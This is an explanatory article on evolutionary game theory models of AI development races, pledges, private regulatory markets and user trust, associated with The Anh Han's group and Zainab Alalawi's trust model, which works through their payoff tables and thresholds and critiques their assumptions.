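# Zainab Alalawi's model of trust and AI regulation, and the AI race models of The Anh Han's group

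## Evolutionary game theory and the 2020 model of an AI race

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) present a mathematical model of three groups: users, who decide whether to trust an AI system; creators, the companies that develop the system and decide whether to make it safe; and regulators, who decide whether to enforce the rules. The model belongs to a line of work led by The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in England, that began with a model of creators racing one another to a breakthrough. The later models use the same method as the race model, and several also use its payoffs.

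The method is evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread when people copy those who do better. A game here is a table of payoffs, which measure how well each player does for each combination of behaviours. Classical game theory assumes that players are rational and know that the others are too. In their review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out that this easily leads to an infinite regress, with A thinking about B, who is thinking about A. In the 1970s, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price avoided this problem by replacing the two reasoners with a population in which behaviours with higher payoffs become more common. In social settings, this happens through imitation. Alalawi and colleagues chose the method for much the same reason, since it doesn't require them to assume that everyone is fully rational and has complete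 information.

### Copying, takeovers and the long run

One small example is enough to show all the parts. Ten creators meet in pairs, and each works either safely or unsafely. Two safe creators earn 10 each and two unsafe ones earn 4.5 each. When a safe creator meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one earns 9 and the safe one nothing. (These numbers will come back as a special case of the race.)

Suppose five creators are safe and five unsafe, and each meets the other nine. The safe ones then average about 4.4 and the unsafe ones 7. Now one creator compares itself with another and decides whether to switch. Han's group uses the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, borrowed from statistical mechanics. A creator with payoff f_A copies a creator with payoff f_B with probability

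1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The number β, the strength of selection, sets how closely copying follows payoffs. At β = 0, a creator has a 50% chance of copying another, whatever their payoffs. In the example, a safe creator copies an unsafe one 56% of the time at β = 0.1 and 93% of the time at β = 1. Creators also copy others with lower payoffs, but less often.

Imitation alone would get stuck as soon as all ten creators behaved alike, so the models add rare random changes: now and then a creator tries something without copying anyone. The modellers take these changes to be so rare that one behaviour has driven out the other before the next change arrives. What matters then is the fixation probability, the chance that one newcomer's behaviour takes over the whole population. For a population of Z players it is

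ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(−β Σⱼ [f_new(j) − f_old(j)])),

where i runs from 1 to Z − 1, j runs from 1 to i, and f_new(j) and f_old(j) are the average payoffs of the two behaviours when j players have taken up the new one. If payoffs made no difference, the chance would be 1/Z, or 10% here. With β = 0.1, a single unsafe newcomer takes over a safe population 17% of the time, and a single safe newcomer takes over an unsafe population 1.7% of the time.

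These two chances determine the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. Unsafe newcomers succeed in taking over ten times as often as safe ones, so the ten creators are all unsafe about 91% of the time, even though each would earn more than twice as much if all were safe.

In large populations, the behaviour with the higher fixation probability is the risk-dominant one, meaning the one that does better on average against an even mix of both. Safe work earns 10 + 0 against such a mix and unsafe work earns 9 + 4.5, so unsafe work is risk-dominant. Traulsen and Hauert show that under the Fermi rule this relationship holds at any strength of selection.

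In a very large population chance averages out, and the replicator equation describes the change directly. If x is the share of safe creators,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_safe − f_unsafe).

In the example, the payoff difference is 5.5x − 4.5, so safe behaviour grows only when more than 82% of creators are already safe. It dies out if the share is lower.

### The race

Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts released their race model as a preprint, *To regulate or not*, in 2019 and published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. In the preprint, two creators each need W development steps to reach supremacy in some domain of AI. The first to get there wins a prize B, which they split if they arrive together. Each step also earns them money from a market worth b, which they share in proportion to their speed.

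A safe creator pays a cost c at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe creator pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1, so it finishes in W/s steps, but it runs two risks. With probability p_r, a disaster wipes out everything it has earned; a creator that cuts corners half the time runs half that risk. At each step, others may also find out about the unsafe work, with probability p_fo, and the creator then loses that step's income.

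The paper mostly uses c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. Ignoring the prize and both risks, two safe creators earn 1 each per step, and two unsafe creators earn 2 each. In a mixed pair, the unsafe creator earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

Creators follow one of three strategies. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous step. Han and colleagues included this conditional strategy, known as "tit for tat" in research on cooperation, because creators who see a rival cutting corners may do the same to avoid falling behind.

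### The short race and its thresholds

A race is short when the prize, spread over the steps, dwarfs the income from each step. With W = 100 the prize is worth 100 per step against a market of 4, so b and c hardly matter. Han and colleagues count payoffs as averages per step. Two safe creators each get B/(2W). Two unsafe ones share the same prize but reach it s times sooner, and they keep it only if no disaster strikes, which makes (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) each. In a mixed pair the unsafe creator takes the whole prize and the safe one gets practically nothing. Divided by B/(2W), the payoffs look like this:

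| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe creator earns | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe creator earns | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

Both thresholds of the paper come straight out of this table. Universal safety pays better than universal corner-cutting when 1 > s(1 − p_r), that is, when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Copying leads to safety when safe work is risk-dominant. That requires 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), or

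p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The ten creators in the earlier example were running this race at p_r = 0.7, with payoffs multiplied by ten. Neither the conditional strategy nor detection moves the thresholds. A creator that takes a single safe step against an unsafe rival falls behind for good and loses the prize. A creator that is found out loses one step's income but never the prize, and the 2020 model gives the same thresholds with p_fo at 0.5.

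Han and colleagues call the range of p_r between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone. In this range, all creators would be better off developing safely, but copying success leads to unsafe development. At p_r = 0.6, for instance, a population of unsafe creators earns 60% of what a safe one would. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation raises welfare in this zone, but they expect it to do harm below 0.33. At p_r = 0.1, unsafe creators earn 1.35 and safe ones would earn 1, so enforcing safety would reduce their payoff by about a quarter. Above 0.78, creators become safe by copying alone, so a rule adds nothing. With more than two teams in the race, the lower border stays the same and the upper one rises, to 0.94 for five teams, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

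The claim that regulation can do harm depends on two choices about how payoffs are calculated. One is to average them per step, which rewards finishing early. If creators cared about their total winnings instead, two unsafe creators would share the same prize as two safe ones but also risk disaster. Safety would then be better for both at any p_r above zero, and there would be no zone where regulation does harm. Averaging is a reasonable assumption if the winner can go straight on to the next race, or if finishing early makes the technology's benefits start sooner.

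The other choice is to measure welfare by the creators' payoffs alone. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster also hurts the rival, and the borders of the short race did not move. Neither version includes losses to anyone outside the race. In a later overview, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend a focus on the developer's own risk by saying that many of the worst dangers of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. Even if that is right, damage to third parties would still matter to a regulator, and counting it would push the lower border below 0.33.

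### The long race

When the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so market income determines which strategy pays better. Without detection, universal safety now pays better when 1 > 2(1 − p_r), that is, when p_r is above 0.5, regardless of the speed advantage. By the model's formulas, however, the conditional strategy is risk-dominant against constant corner-cutting from p_r = 0.25 upwards. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the dilemma is therefore reversed, and copying favours caution although all creators would earn more from unsafe work. Han and colleagues infer that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range, for example through lighter monitoring. In an article for general readers in The Conversation, members of the team drew on this result to recommend regulating "AI sprints" first, and warned that regulating "AI marathons" could stifle them.

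The 0.25 threshold depends on the preprint's payoff table, which assigns the conditional creator no risk of disaster against an unsafe rival, even though that creator is itself unsafe at every step except the first. If it bears the same p_r as its rival, the threshold rises to 0.5, exactly where universal safety starts to give higher payoffs than universal corner-cutting, and the backwards dilemma disappears from unmonitored long races. Some of the dilemma remains under monitoring. With p_fo = 0.3, always-safe creators are risk-dominant from a p_r of about 0.34, while universal corner-cutting would give higher payoffs up to 0.45. The model therefore still gives some support to the advice to relax monitoring, but over a smaller range than the paper gives. That advice also relies on a measure of welfare that counts only creators.

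### Do large companies copy one another?

A handful of very large companies build the most advanced AI, and they employ staff to think ahead, so they may not behave like a population of imitators. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) raise this objection in a footnote to *Both Eyes Open*, a study of private regulators that builds on the race model. They grant that large companies may be more forward-looking than small ones and less likely to learn from their peers by imitation. They still regard evolutionary game theory as a useful first approximation, and mention its close ties to agent-based simulation and reinforcement learning. In the main text they add that even a few companies will be active in many applications of AI, without knowing what each is worth, and will probably experiment and imitate whoever does well.

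That is plausible, but Bova and colleagues only expect it and offer no evidence of companies doing it. The payoff table supports a better reply, which applies to two creators who calculate their payoffs and never copy others. Against an unsafe rival, unsafe work is always better, because a safe creator gets nothing. Against a safe rival, unsafe work is better whenever 2s(1 − p_r) > 1, or p_r < 1 − 1/(2s). At s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.67.

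| Disaster risk (s = 1.5) | Better for both creators | Best answer to a safe rival | Copying leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| above 0.78 | safe | safe | safe |

Up to a disaster risk of 0.67, the dilemma zone is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which creators who calculate their best move end up as unsafe as those who copy others. The assumption about copying changes the outcome only between 0.67 and 0.78, where two creators who trusted each other could both stay safe but a population of imitators would not. With five teams in one race, the corresponding range is 0.87 to 0.94.

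If the companies do copy but there are only a few of them, the dilemma zone is wider. Han and colleagues used a population of 100. Traulsen and Hauert give the exact condition for small populations, which for the short race becomes p_r > 1 − (Z − 2)/((3Z − 2)s). For five creators who race in pairs, the zone's upper border rises from 0.78 to 0.85. A creator never competes against itself, so a lone unsafe creator meets only safe rivals, while each safe creator has to face the unsafe one. This difference matters more when there are fewer creators.

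The objection still has some force. Companies that look ahead can sign agreements, or hold back now because they expect to face the same rival in the next race, and the model includes neither possibility.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 online participants played this race in pairs, as competing companies. The speed advantage was 1.5 and the payoffs per round were the 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 given above. The races were much shorter, at nine rounds on average, and the prize was 100 units. The paper's equilibrium analysis for these rules favours an unsafe start at a maximum risk of 0.6 and conditional safety at 0.9, but the participants chose unsafe development about equally often at both levels. Players were more likely to choose it after their rival had done so, or when they were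 behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered, and people recruited online are very different from a company's board. Still, the participants look more like the conditional strategy than like players who respond to the level of risk. To fit their choices with an evolutionary model, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying very noisy, with β at 0.01.

None of the payoffs in the race model come from measurements. The abstract of the 2020 journal version of *To Regulate or Not* explains that there was "no easy access to data describing this alleged AI race", so the work had to rely on theory. The thresholds are therefore best read as formulas. If cutting corners made creators 10% faster, the dilemma zone would run from 0.09 to 0.70, and if it made them three times as fast, from 0.67 to 0.89. A regulator would need values for s and p_r to know which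 zone a real race was in, and Han and colleagues had no estimate of either.

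## How networks, incentives and private regulators change the race

In much of its later work, Han's group looks for measures that a regulator could use without knowing which zone a race is in. Such measures should make creators act more safely inside the dilemma zone and do little harm outside it. The group calls it over-regulation when a measure makes creators work safely even though all of them would earn more by cutting corners.

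### Races on networks

In the original model, every creator races every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2022), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues placed the creators on networks, where each one races and copies only its neighbours.

They compared a fully connected population of 100 creators with a square grid of 1,024, in which each creator has four neighbours, and with two kinds of scale-free network of 1,000 creators. In a scale-free network, most members have few links, while a handful of hubs have very many. Barabási–Albert networks grow as newcomers connect mostly to creators that already have many links. In Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin networks, newcomers connect to both ends of an existing link, which produces many triangles of creators that all race one another.

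The grid made almost no difference, but both scale-free networks reduced unsafe development in much of the dilemma zone, and the one with many triangles reduced it more. Neither scale-free network helped near the low-risk end of the zone, so Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that short races still need regulation, though over a smaller range of risks.

Hubs probably matter because a creator's score is the sum of what it earns in all its races. A hub with 100 links therefore usually outscores a neighbour with two, and the neighbour copies it. In the following example, s = 1.5, p_r = 0.5, and payoffs are in units of B/(2W), which is what a safe creator earns against a safe rival. An unsafe hub with 100 safe neighbours earns 1.5 from each, or 150 in all. Once its neighbours copy it, it earns only 0.75 per link, or 75. A safe hub whose 100 neighbours copy it earns 100, so it looks more successful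 when the two hubs compare scores.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some creators always work safely, regardless of what they earned, starting with the best connected. In a short race with p_r = 0.5, unsafe work fell sharply when the researchers fixed the best-connected creators as safe, and adding creators with fewer links had a smaller effect. At p_r = 0.1, where creators earn more from unsafe work, it fell more gradually. In a fully connected population, fixing 10% of creators as safe changed very little.

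Long races were far more sensitive to permanently safe creators. One in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make everyone safe in most runs, including at risk levels where creators would have earned more from unsafe work. Without such a creator, the hubs in a long race tended to be unsafe, and the networks increased unsafe development even at some risk levels where safe work would have earned more. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that long races hardly need a policy to encourage risk-taking, and that in short races a regulator could concentrate on a few well-connected companies.

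That advice depends heavily on scoring each creator by its total payoff. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each creator's score by its number of links, the benefit of scale-free networks nearly vanished. A start-up that compares total profits will copy a giant simply because the giant is in more markets, but size gives the giant no special influence if the start-up compares profit per product. The simulations don't show which comparison real companies make, and the networks are standard mathematical constructions, not maps of the AI industry.

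### Penalties, rewards and pledges

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020; published in *PLOS ONE* in 2021), safe creators can also directly change a rival's speed, which decides who gets the prize in a short race. A punishing creator slows an unsafe rival by s_β, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and loses s_α of its own speed. A rewarding creator speeds up a safe rival by s_β, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, and also loses s_α.

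Penalties can work even when they are very wasteful. If punishing stops both creators, neither wins the prize, but punishers still do well when they race each other. Safe work then becomes risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone.

Over-regulation arises when a penalty slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. Suppose safe creators move at speed 1 and unsafe ones at s = 1.5, and punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 and the rival by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the unsafe creator at 0.5, so the punisher wins. In units of B/(2W), it earns 1 against another punisher and about 1.4 against an unsafe rival, which gets practically nothing. Two unsafe creators earn at most 1.5 each, even with no risk of disaster. Punishing is therefore risk-dominant at every level of risk, including those at which the creators would all earn more by cutting corners.

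Rewards have a built-in leak that prevents this. A rewarding creator is risk-dominant against an unsafe one when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

With s = 1.5, a reward that gives the recipient 3 and takes 1.5 from the giver lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44. However, safe creators that accept rewards but give none earn more than the rewarders and replace them. Unsafe creators can then return. In the dilemma zone, this makes rewards weaker than penalties, except when a reward takes a lot from the giver and gives the recipient much more. At low risk, it is useful for unsafe creators to displace the safe ones, because this prevents over-regulation. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while the risk is unknown and penalties where people can tell early that it is high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

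In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021; published in *Technology in Society* in 2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled penalties that apply only to broken promises. Before a race, each of two creators can offer to pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both offer. A creator that then works unsafely may be slowed by its rival or by an outside institution. A creator that refuses to pledge can work unsafely without penalty, but a rival that was willing to pledge will then work unsafely too.

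This last rule explains most of the result. Let q = s(1 − p_r) be what each of two unsafe creators earns. Two pledgers earn 1 each. A pledger and a refuser both work unsafely and earn q each, as do two refusers. Leaving aside the small cost of making a pledge, pledging is risk-dominant against refusing when 1 + q > 2q, which means q < 1, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the lower border of the dilemma zone. Creators come to pledge where safety gives all of them a higher payoff and refuse elsewhere, and no regulator has to know p_r.

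Penalties are still needed to stop creators from pledging and then cheating. In the simulations, some cheaters survived when a penalty slowed the punisher as much as the cheater. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results to punishment by rivals, as long as the institution punished only broken pledges.

In their study of private regulators, Bova and colleagues point out that the scheme leaves a gap because voluntary agreements do not account for harm to outsiders. Two creators have no reason to pledge if both gain from cutting corners and other people bear the damage. For that case, Bova and colleagues want government targets that apply to everyone.

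### A market for regulators

Someone also has to find out which creators are unsafe. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose that governments make companies buy this service from private regulators. They argue that legislatures and public regulators lack the specialised knowledge to write good rules, and that self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. The government would set the targets and license the regulators, who would compete for business and so have a reason to find better methods.

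Bova and colleagues modelled the payments such regulators would need. In their model, 50 regulators oversee 50 creators. A good regulator invests in tools and staff and catches an unsafe creator with probability 0.6 (p_h). A poor one invests nothing and catches nobody (p_l = 0). Without government money, a good regulator loses 1 for each creator it oversees (r_h = −1), while a poor one breaks even (r_l = 0). The government cannot tell good regulators from poor ones.

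The creators observe how good their regulator is before choosing how to work. They may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a good regulator. An unsafe creator that gets caught has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

Good regulators lose money in the model partly because Bova and colleagues expect creators to pay more to regulators who will judge them favourably. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the companies choose and pay those auditors themselves, lenient auditors could also earn more than strict ones.

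### Why bounty payments fail

A bounty payment rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe creator. This design has a flaw, although it looks efficient because the government pays only for results. Backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then the moves before it, reveals the flaw.

The creators move last. These are their payoffs at s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, inside the dilemma zone, again in units of B/(2W) and without the small cost of safety:

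| | Under a poor regulator | Under a good regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe creator, safe rival | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe creator, safe rival | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| Safe creator, unsafe rival | 0 | 0.80 |
| Unsafe creator, unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.50 |

(The formula that Bova and colleagues print for an unsafe creator with a safe rival lacks the factor s in one term. The table restores it, because without it the payoffs would not match the original race when detection is zero.)

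Under a poor regulator, a creator earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but under a good regulator it earns more by being safe.

If the regulator invests, the creators behave, so it catches nobody and loses 1. If it doesn't invest, the creators cut corners and it breaks even. The regulator therefore doesn't invest, and a larger bounty wouldn't change that, because a good regulator would still have nobody to collect it on.

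The simulations agree. The paper sets the government payment g at 1.2, and in the long run regulators stay poor and creators stay unsafe throughout the dilemma zone. These are the regulator's earnings per creator:

| | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Creators always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
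| Creators safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

At g = 1.2, the bounty is too small to cover the cost of investing even when every creator is unsafe, because a good regulator catches only 60% of them. The simulation is therefore a rather easy test of the claim that bounties fail. A bounty above 1.67 would attract good regulators for as long as creators stayed unsafe. Bova and colleagues maintain that spending more on bounties would not reduce risk. Under their payoffs, large bounties might produce periods of good regulation, but each period would make creators safer and so remove the bounty income that funded it.

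They also warn that when creators behave well, a regulator that depends on bounties for its income has a reason to exaggerate or invent violations.

### Why vigilant payments work better

With a vigilant payment, the government pays the regulator g for every creator it oversees and takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe one. Creators still behave only under a good regulator, so a good regulator keeps the payment and earns r_h + g. A poor one earns r_l + g·p_l². (The square presumably comes from having to catch both of two unsafe rivals.) Investing pays when r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l², or

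g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²).

With the paper's numbers, the right-hand side is 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough. It leaves a good regulator with 0.2 and a poor one with nothing. If poor regulators caught half the unsafe creators, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

In the simulations, many but not all regulators in the dilemma zone become good. Under a good regulator, creators that are safe only when watched behave exactly like creators that are always safe, so chance can replace the first kind with the second. Regulators can then stop investing and still keep the payment, which raises their earnings from 0.2 to 1.2. After that, unsafe creators can return. Recovery is slow because a good regulator among always-unsafe creators loses most of its payments.

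A much larger payment, g, would solve that last problem. It would have to be above 2.8 according to the printed payoffs, although Bova and colleagues report the change at g = 2. But regulators would then also invest where they cannot deter anyone, and they would slow creators in low-risk races. Bova and colleagues prefer to keep g low and accept some unsafe work in the dilemma zone.

The detection rate involves a similar trade-off. At a rate of p_h = 0.6, safe work is risk-dominant for creators under a good regulator when p_r is above roughly 1 − 0.89/s. This threshold is close to the lower border of the dilemma zone, 1 − 1/s, and Bova and colleagues find that a rate of about 0.6 fits best. At a rate of 0.9 and s = 1.5, creators would work safely even if there were no risk. A government could respond to such a high rate with milder penalties, which seems more sensible than asking regulators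 to look less carefully.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that does the inspecting itself, at the same detection rate. Unlike the private regulators, the government completely removed unsafe work from the dilemma zone. Outside the zone, it lowered creators' payoffs far more, because it kept catching and slowing them in races where they earned more by taking risks. Private regulators could not deter creators in those races, so they lost their payments and mostly stopped investing. The market still led to some over-regulation, but much less than the government did.

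How much this matters depends on the risk and speed of real races. As an illustration, Bova and colleagues suppose that large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and that skipping safety makes development about four times as fast. The dilemma zone then begins at a risk of 75%, and the market would mainly bring over-regulation. When they added harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefit of having the technology sooner, over-regulation was no longer an important concern. This also weakens the case for private regulators over public ones, because over-regulation was the main objection to direct government inspection.

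### Who catches the regulators' misses?

The regulators' payoffs depend on a strong assumption about the government. A poor regulator with an unsafe creator always loses its payment, which assumes that the government discovers every case the regulator missed. If the government discovers only a share m of them, a poor regulator keeps g(1 − m) on average, and investing is worthwhile only if g > 1/m. At g = 1.2, the government would have to find more than 83% of the missed cases, while a good private regulator catches 60% of unsafe creators.

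Bova and colleagues accept that vigilant payments need a government with strong monitoring of its own, and they describe private and public regulation as complements. The journal version of their paper, published in May 2024 in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity*, adds that the government must monitor AI incidents to take payments back. That makes the assumption easier to believe, since a failure is usually easier to spot after it has done damage. But unsafe work doesn't always end in an incident. If disasters were the government's only evidence, it would discover a share p_r of the misses, and at p_r = 0.6 the payment would have to exceed 1.67. Waiting for an incident is also a poor way to police a risk when even one disaster would be unacceptable.

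The journal version keeps the model and its main numbers. It calls the regulators "auditors" and the bounties "adversarial incentives", and adds tests of the assumptions. Mixing bounties with vigilant payments only weakened the vigilant payments. If good regulators cost no more than poor ones, good ones became the norm. Reducing the number of regulators from 50 to 10 made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between regulators, which Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on. Bova and colleagues expect that with competition included, having few regulators would mean fewer good ones.

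Reducing the number of creators to 10 did weaken the results. The creators' behaviour became noisier, and fewer regulators invested when the race was in the dilemma zone, where good regulators are needed. Bova and colleagues concede that with so few creators, auditing may no longer be enough to protect society from the systems of large companies. The model also leaves out bribery and other collusion. They warn that when the prize for being first is large, a creator could offer a regulator more for its approval than the government pays for its vigilance.

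## The trust model of users, creators and regulators

Unlike the race models, the trust model includes the people who use the finished product. It leaves out the race, because each creator deals with one user and one regulator but not with rival creators.

### From healthcare to AI

Alalawi, Han and colleagues had already modelled three separate groups in *Pathways to Good Healthcare Services and Patient Satisfaction* (2019): public providers, private providers and patients of Britain's National Health Service. Providers choose whether to offer treatment, and patients choose whether to accept it. When providers gained little reputation from treating patients, all three groups refused to cooperate 99% of the time. The team then let patients complain of negligence, which reduced the patient's payoff by 0.5 and the provider's by 1.5. All three groups then cooperated at least 79.6% of the time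 if patients benefited enough from treatment. The team still thought punishment reduced payoffs a lot for the improvement it brought, and planned to study punishment by an institution next.

Yifeng Zeng and Han supervised Alalawi's doctorate, which Teesside awarded in June 2024. The thesis, *A Pathway to Better Cooperation in the Healthcare Business Model*, extends the healthcare model to groups of different sizes and does not deal with AI.

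In the trust model, an institution does the punishing. Alalawi and colleagues cite the healthcare paper for the method of handling three populations and use some of the same numbers: groups of 100, a selection strength of 0.1, and a punishment that lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the punished party's by 1.5. The work came out of a workshop on modelling AI governance, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The preprint dates from March 2024, and *Applied Mathematics and Computation* published the paper online in July 2025, in a volume dated January 2026. The eleven authors are listed alphabetically and the preprint doesn't state who did what, so Alalawi being listed first does not show who led the work. Han is the corresponding author.

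### The payoffs

Each game has one user, one creator and one regulator. In this model, trusting an AI system means adopting it. Three letters describe the outcome, in the order user, creator, regulator. For the user, T means trust and N means no trust. For the creator, C means complying with the safety rules and D means not complying. For the regulator, C means enforcing the rules and D means not enforcing them. In TCD, for example, the user adopts a safe system and the regulator does not enforce the rules.

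| State | User | Creator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | bU | bP − cP | bR − cR |
| TCD | bU | bP − cP | bR |
| TDC | εbU | bP − u | bR − cR − v |
| TDD | εbU | bP | bR |
| NCC | 0 | −cP | −cR |
| NCD | 0 | −cP | 0 |
| NDC | 0 | 0 | −cR |
| NDD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a user adopts an AI system, the user gains a benefit bU, the creator gains bP and the regulator gains bR in funding. Safety costs the creator cP, and enforcement costs the regulator cR. A regulator that catches an unsafe creator imposes a penalty u, at a cost of v to itself. ε (epsilon) is the share of the user's benefit that remains when the system is unsafe. An unsafe system is half as useful as a safe one when ε = 0.5, and does the user more harm than good when ε is negative.

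All these values are assumptions. In most of the examples, the three benefits are 4, the three costs cP, cR and v are 0.5, and the penalty u is 1.5. At TCC the user then earns 4 and the creator and regulator earn 3.5 each, while at NDD nobody earns anything. All three groups would prefer TCC to NDD, but they may not reach TCC by copying.

### Why enforcement disappears

Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of creators that comply and z the share of regulators that enforce. Averaging over the table gives what each group gains from the cooperative choice:

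- a user gains bU[y + ε(1 − y)] by trusting;
- a creator gains uxz − cP by complying;
- a regulator gains −cR − x(1 − y)v by enforcing.

In a very large population, the replicator equation makes each share rise when the gain is positive and fall when it is negative. The regulator's gain from enforcing is always negative. Enforcement costs cR even when every creator is safe, and catching an unsafe creator costs another v. The regulator's funding is the same whether or not it enforces, so regulators stop enforcing. Once z is close to zero, creators save cP by ignoring the rules, so they become unsafe. A higher penalty cannot prevent this, because no regulator is left to impose it.

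Users' choice then depends only on the sign of ε. If ε is positive, they adopt the unsafe system because it is still better than nothing, and the population ends at TDD. The population ends at NDD if ε is negative, because users don't adopt. Widespread adoption in this model therefore doesn't show that a system is safe. At ε = 0.01, all users adopt the unsafe system, though they earn 0.04 each and would earn 4 from a safe one.

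### Rewards for catches produce a cycle

In the second version, a regulator receives a reward bfo for every unsafe creator it catches, and its gain from enforcing becomes

−cR + x(1 − y)(bfo − v).

Suppose the reward is 2 and all users trust. Each state then gives one group a reason to switch:

| State | Who switches | Gain | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | Regulators stop enforcing | 0.5 | TCD |
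| TCD | Creators stop complying | 0.5 | TDD |
| TDD | Regulators start enforcing | 1 | TDC |
| TDC | Creators start complying | 1 | TCC |

The cycle never settles at TCC, however large the reward, because a regulator who catches no one earns no reward and can gain 0.5 by stopping enforcement. If the reward is below cR + v, which is 1 here, regulators never start enforcing and the population stays at TDD.

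In a very large population with full trust, compliance (y) and enforcement (z) cycle around the point y = 2/3, z = 1/3. The quantity y²(1 − y)z(1 − z)² stays constant, so each path is a closed loop whose size depends on the starting shares. Over a full cycle, compliance averages 1 − cR/(bfo − v) and enforcement averages cP/u. A harsher penalty therefore reduces average enforcement but does not change average compliance. Only the regulators' own payoffs change average compliance, which a reward of 5.5 would raise from 67% to 90%. In groups of 100 that change one at a time, the fixation formula again gives average compliance of about two-thirds, but the larger reward raises it only to 75%, and doubling the penalty raises it to 73%.

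This reward is a bounty and has the same flaw as the bounties in Bova's model. In the trust model, however, creators change their behaviour only by copying others, so regulators can collect rewards for a while. Bounties therefore have some effect, but only while some creators are unsafe.

Full trust is also harder to reach when unsafe AI is harmful. Alalawi and colleagues followed the equations from different starting shares of cooperators. At ε = −0.5, trust took hold when half of each group cooperated at the start, but not when a tenth did. At ε = −1, it took hold from neither starting point. Users gain from trusting only if y is above −ε/(1 − ε), which is a third at ε = −0.5 and a half at ε = −1. When half of each group cooperates, a creator loses 0.125 by complying, so compliance falls at first. At ε = −1, this fall is enough to drive users away, and regulators then lose their rewards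 too. In the simulations with 100 players per group, trust never evolved at a negative ε in this version of the model.

### Conditional trust

In the third version, users know before each game whether the regulator enforces the rules, and they choose between conditional trust and no trust. Conditional trust means adopting the system only if the regulator enforces. An idle regulator then loses its funding bR, because nobody adopts. The gains become

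- bU·z[y + ε(1 − y)] for a user who trusts conditionally;
- uxz − cP for a creator that complies;
- −cR + bR·x + (bfo − v)x(1 − y) for a regulator that enforces.

TCC can now last. A user who leaves it loses bU. A creator that cuts corners saves cP but pays u, so it loses if u > cP. A regulator that stops saves cR but loses bR, so it loses if

bR > cR.

With funding of 4, this condition holds when enforcement costs 0.5 and fails when it costs 5, the two values that Alalawi and colleagues compare. At the lower cost, their simulations led to trust, safety and enforcement for every reward size and both signs of ε.

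Conditional trust gives a population a way out of NDD. In the earlier versions of the model, a user who tries trusting at NDD adopts an unsafe system and loses 2 if ε = −0.5. A conditional truster sees that the regulator is idle, adopts nothing and earns zero, like everyone else, so conditional trust can spread by chance. In a group of 100, a single conditional truster has a 1% chance of taking over. After that, a regulator gains 3 by starting to enforce, even without a reward, and a creator then gains 1 by complying.

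Attempts to reach TCC often fail at the last step, when regulators enforce but creators are still unsafe. Enforcement then makes conditional trusters adopt a harmful system, and at ε = −0.5 they give up about twice as often as creators start to comply. But the population can try again, and it hardly ever leaves TCC once it gets there, so by the fixation formula it spends more than 99% of its time in that state. A very large population can't rely on chance in this way. It needs some conditional trusters from the start before regulators benefit from enforcing, at least 14% if there is no reward and every creator is unsafe.

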